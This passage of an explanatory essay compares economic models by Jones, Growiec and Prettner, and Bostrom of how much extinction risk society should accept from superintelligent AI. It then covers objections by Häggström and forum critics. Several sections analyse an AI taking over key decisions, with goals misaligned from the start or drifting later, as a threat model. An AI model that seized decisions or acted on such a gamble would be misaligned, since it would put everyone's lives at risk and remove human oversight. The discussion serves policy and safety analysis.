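| Relative risk aversion | Best running time | Consumption at the end, compared with now | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's loss is 12% and the gain is still 10%, so society should not run the AI at all, whatever its risk aversion. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration. Since switching from one to the other reverses the decision to run the AI, the 33% figure is unreliable.

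The total risks in the table cannot be converted into cost ratios, because a cost ratio depends on the largest risk worth taking and the table gives the risk at the best stopping time. With log utility, running the AI for 40 years is best, but running it for 90 years is still slightly better than never starting. Running it becomes only as good as never starting at about 95 years, when the total risk is 61%. With a risk aversion of 2, that point comes at 10 years, when the total risk is just under 10%.

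Jones's second model does ask a yes-or-no question. Society can adopt an AI that carries a single, immediate risk of extinction and afterwards makes consumption grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and an AI that halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. The highest acceptable risks are:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
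|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

These figures imply values for the cost ratio, R. In the 10% growth column, R is about 1.9 with almost log utility, 19 with a risk aversion of 2, and 52 with a risk aversion of 3. Halving the death rate reduces the last two ratios to about 2.4 and 2.8.

### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

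Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study an AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people. They argue that growth can accelerate dramatically only if such an AI takes over the important decisions, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow everything down. In their analysis, consumption grows quickly forever if the AI's goals match humanity's and stay that way, but everyone dies immediately if its goals are wrong from the start.

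Let W₀ be total discounted utility without a takeover, when consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and W the total after a successful one. Extinction has a utility of zero, so the takeover is worthwhile if the chance of immediate extinction is below

1 − W₀/W.

With a discount rate of 3% a year, the limits are:

| Growth after a successful takeover | Relative risk aversion 0.7 | 1 (log utility) | 1.5 | 2 |
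|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | Any risk below 100% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 20% | Any risk below 100% | 35% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| 30% | Any risk below 100% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | Any risk below 100% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

Growiec and Prettner treat a risk aversion of 1.5 and 30% growth as a reasonable case. The highest acceptable probability of catastrophe in that case is 0.28%, according to the paper's table and formula, which corresponds to an R of about 356. (The paper's text gives the limit as 0.0028%, but the table and formula give a probability of 0.0028.) With log utility, R would be 1.2, and with a risk aversion of 2, it would be about 87,000.

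Growiec and Prettner quote estimates of about 10–25% for the chance of an AI catastrophe from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and 0.38% from a group of forecasters with good records. With a risk aversion of 1.5, even the forecasters' figure is too high to accept. With log utility and 30% growth, all these risks would be acceptable. The estimates allow for the chance that no such AI arrives, so the risk from a takeover itself would be higher.

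An AI can also start out with good goals and later go wrong. In the reasonable case, the acceptable chance of extinction after 50 years is about 1.2%, more than four times the limit for immediate extinction, because discounting makes later deaths count for less. If extinction were eventually certain, the takeover would be worthwhile only if extinction came at least 196 years later, or at least 42 years later with log utility.

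### Why wealth is worth so little in some models

When relative risk aversion is above 1, utility has a ceiling no matter how much people consume. In Jones's yes-or-no model with a risk aversion of 2, total utility is 325 without AI, 342 with 10% growth and 350 with a singularity that makes consumption infinite. Even the singularity therefore raises utility by less than 8%, and society should accept at most a 7.1% chance of losing everything to get it. Halving the death rate raises the ceiling from 350 to 467, because people have more years to enjoy what they consume.

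Log utility puts no ceiling on the value of consumption, so enough growth can justify almost any risk. Jones finds it unappealing that, under log utility, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. But a ceiling is also a strong assumption, and there is little evidence about how people would value consumption far beyond what anyone has experienced.

Growiec and Prettner's limits are so much lower than Jones's partly because today's consumers start closer to the ceiling on utility in Growiec and Prettner's model. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, Americans already have 86% of the highest possible utility from consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and the numbers in their table imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With a risk aversion of 1.5, those people already have 99.5% of the highest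 possible utility, so growth can add very little.

The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If today's consumption were 16 times subsistence, a year of life would be worth 6 years of consumption, and Growiec and Prettner's formula would give a limit of about 16% instead of 0.28%. For a risk aversion of 2, matching Jones's value of life would raise the limit from 0.0012% to about 8%. The lower limits therefore make sense only for someone who accepts the value of life they assume.

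Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their measure of risk aversion comes from studies of how individuals handle money, and that nobody knows whether it also describes how humanity should treat a risk to its existence. Bostrom's 0.26 is not directly comparable with their 1.5, because it applies to years of life instead of consumption.

### Longer lives and a dangerous world

Bostrom counts longer life as the main benefit, Jones adds it as an option, and Growiec and Prettner leave it out. This difference matters because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life. A rich person may have little use for more money but can still gain a great deal from another century of health.

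A safe AI may also protect people from other disasters. If another threat had an immediate 10% chance of killing everyone, and a safe AI would prevent it, Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% would rise to about 10%, since people would face nearly that much risk without the AI. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which set out the waiting rule, Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few percent could become a rational gamble for humanity.

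The alternative to AI could also be safer than these models assume. If medicine without superintelligence gave people 200 more years instead of 40, Bostrom's 97% would fall to 86%, and people would lose less by waiting. Critics on the forum where he posted the paper complained that he had not estimated how likely such medical progress was, or considered cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay, but noted that few people have signed up for cryonics and that research on aging has been slow.

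With a 10% yearly fall in risk and no discounting, increasing life expectancy after success from 1,400 years to a million raises the best risk at launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Once life after success is very long, the main concern is reaching it alive, and making it even longer changes little. The formula therefore does not support one critic, who called 1,400 years arbitrary and suggested that a million would make the model favor an immediate launch in all but extreme cases.

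### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom counts only people alive today. Suppose that humanity would last another million years at its present size without AI, and that every year of life counts equally. Extinction would then eliminate a million years of life per person now alive. If a successful launch still added only 1,360 years per person now alive, R would be about 735 and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 0.14%.

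But future people might also benefit from the AI. If success made the whole million years 10% more valuable, the gain would be about 101,000 years per person, and the acceptable risk would rise to about 9%. Counting future people therefore raises the losses from both wrongly deploying and wrongly withholding the AI, and the acceptable risk depends on whether AI would improve their lives as well as endanger their existence.

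Jones finds the same thing by reducing the discount rate, which gives more weight to the future. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for a singularity:

| Relative risk aversion | Death rate unchanged, original discounting | Death rate unchanged, less discounting | Death rate halved, original discounting | Death rate halved, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
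| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

Giving more weight to the future makes society more cautious if AI only makes people richer, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if AI also makes people live longer, giving more weight to the future can justify a very large risk. The 91% figure depends on adding up everyone's utility while the birth rate stays the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

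Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. In their table, this is true for log utility but not for a risk aversion of 1.5. With log utility and 30% growth, reducing the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the same reduction lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility then has a ceiling, and a patient society would get close to it through ordinary growth, so it has little reason to risk extinction to get there sooner.

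Giving weight to future people can also justify a longer wait. A delay of several decades could deprive most people now alive of their chance at a longer life, but it is a very small part of a million-year future. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays in developing technology could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

In his new model, even a small concern for future people lengthens the wait before launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. If only people alive today count and there is no discounting, the best choice is to launch after about 9 years at a risk of 32%, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. One forum commenter asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of this life expectancy for future generations. They could then wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%. Waiting until the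 risk fell to 1% would take 76 years and reduce their life expectancy to about 240 years.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that people care about more than how long and how well they live. He argues that most would not accept even a small chance of everyone dying in exchange for living to 1,000, and that many care about future generations. Forum critics added that people want their children to live and want a world they can still understand. A doctor who ignored such wishes and operated because the average outcome was better would be treating the patient without consent.

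Bostrom's paper discusses concern for relatives but concludes that much of it may cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. This does not address the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. Bostrom replied on the forum that that wish belongs in a separate analysis that counts future people.

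He also said that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view that is worth studying separately, and noted that his earlier papers focused on future generations. When critics called it an unrealistic basis for public policy, he answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future. The critics replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and much longer for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

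Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone dies. Under the formula, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years is then no worse than a 97% chance of killing everyone. The critic considered the certain killing plainly horrible and the gamble even worse, because it could leave nobody to rebuild.

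Bostrom replied that the yes-or-no model shows only that launching at a 97% risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He introduced the later models because this one leaves out so much. He added that deliberately killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. The critic answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. Jones notes a similar limitation in his own work, which treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. People who think extinction is worse have reason to set a lower limit on risk.

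The model also treats death as the worst outcome, but one critic feared that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good. H would then be 1,440 instead of 40, R would be about 1.06, and the confidence needed to launch would rise from 3% to 51%.

Häggström also complains about how people will use the paper. He accuses Bostrom of arguing for moving fast while leaving himself room to claim that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does state that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, from driving research underground to becoming permanent. But he also sums up his practical message as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and policymakers may remember the slogan better than the qualifications.

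Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched a superintelligence. Requiring unanimity would amount to a ban, which even he considers excessive. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall instead to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, a planner with log utility would accept up to a 45% chance of extinction, compared with 0.28% for a planner whose risk aversion is 1.5, given the same evidence about the AI.
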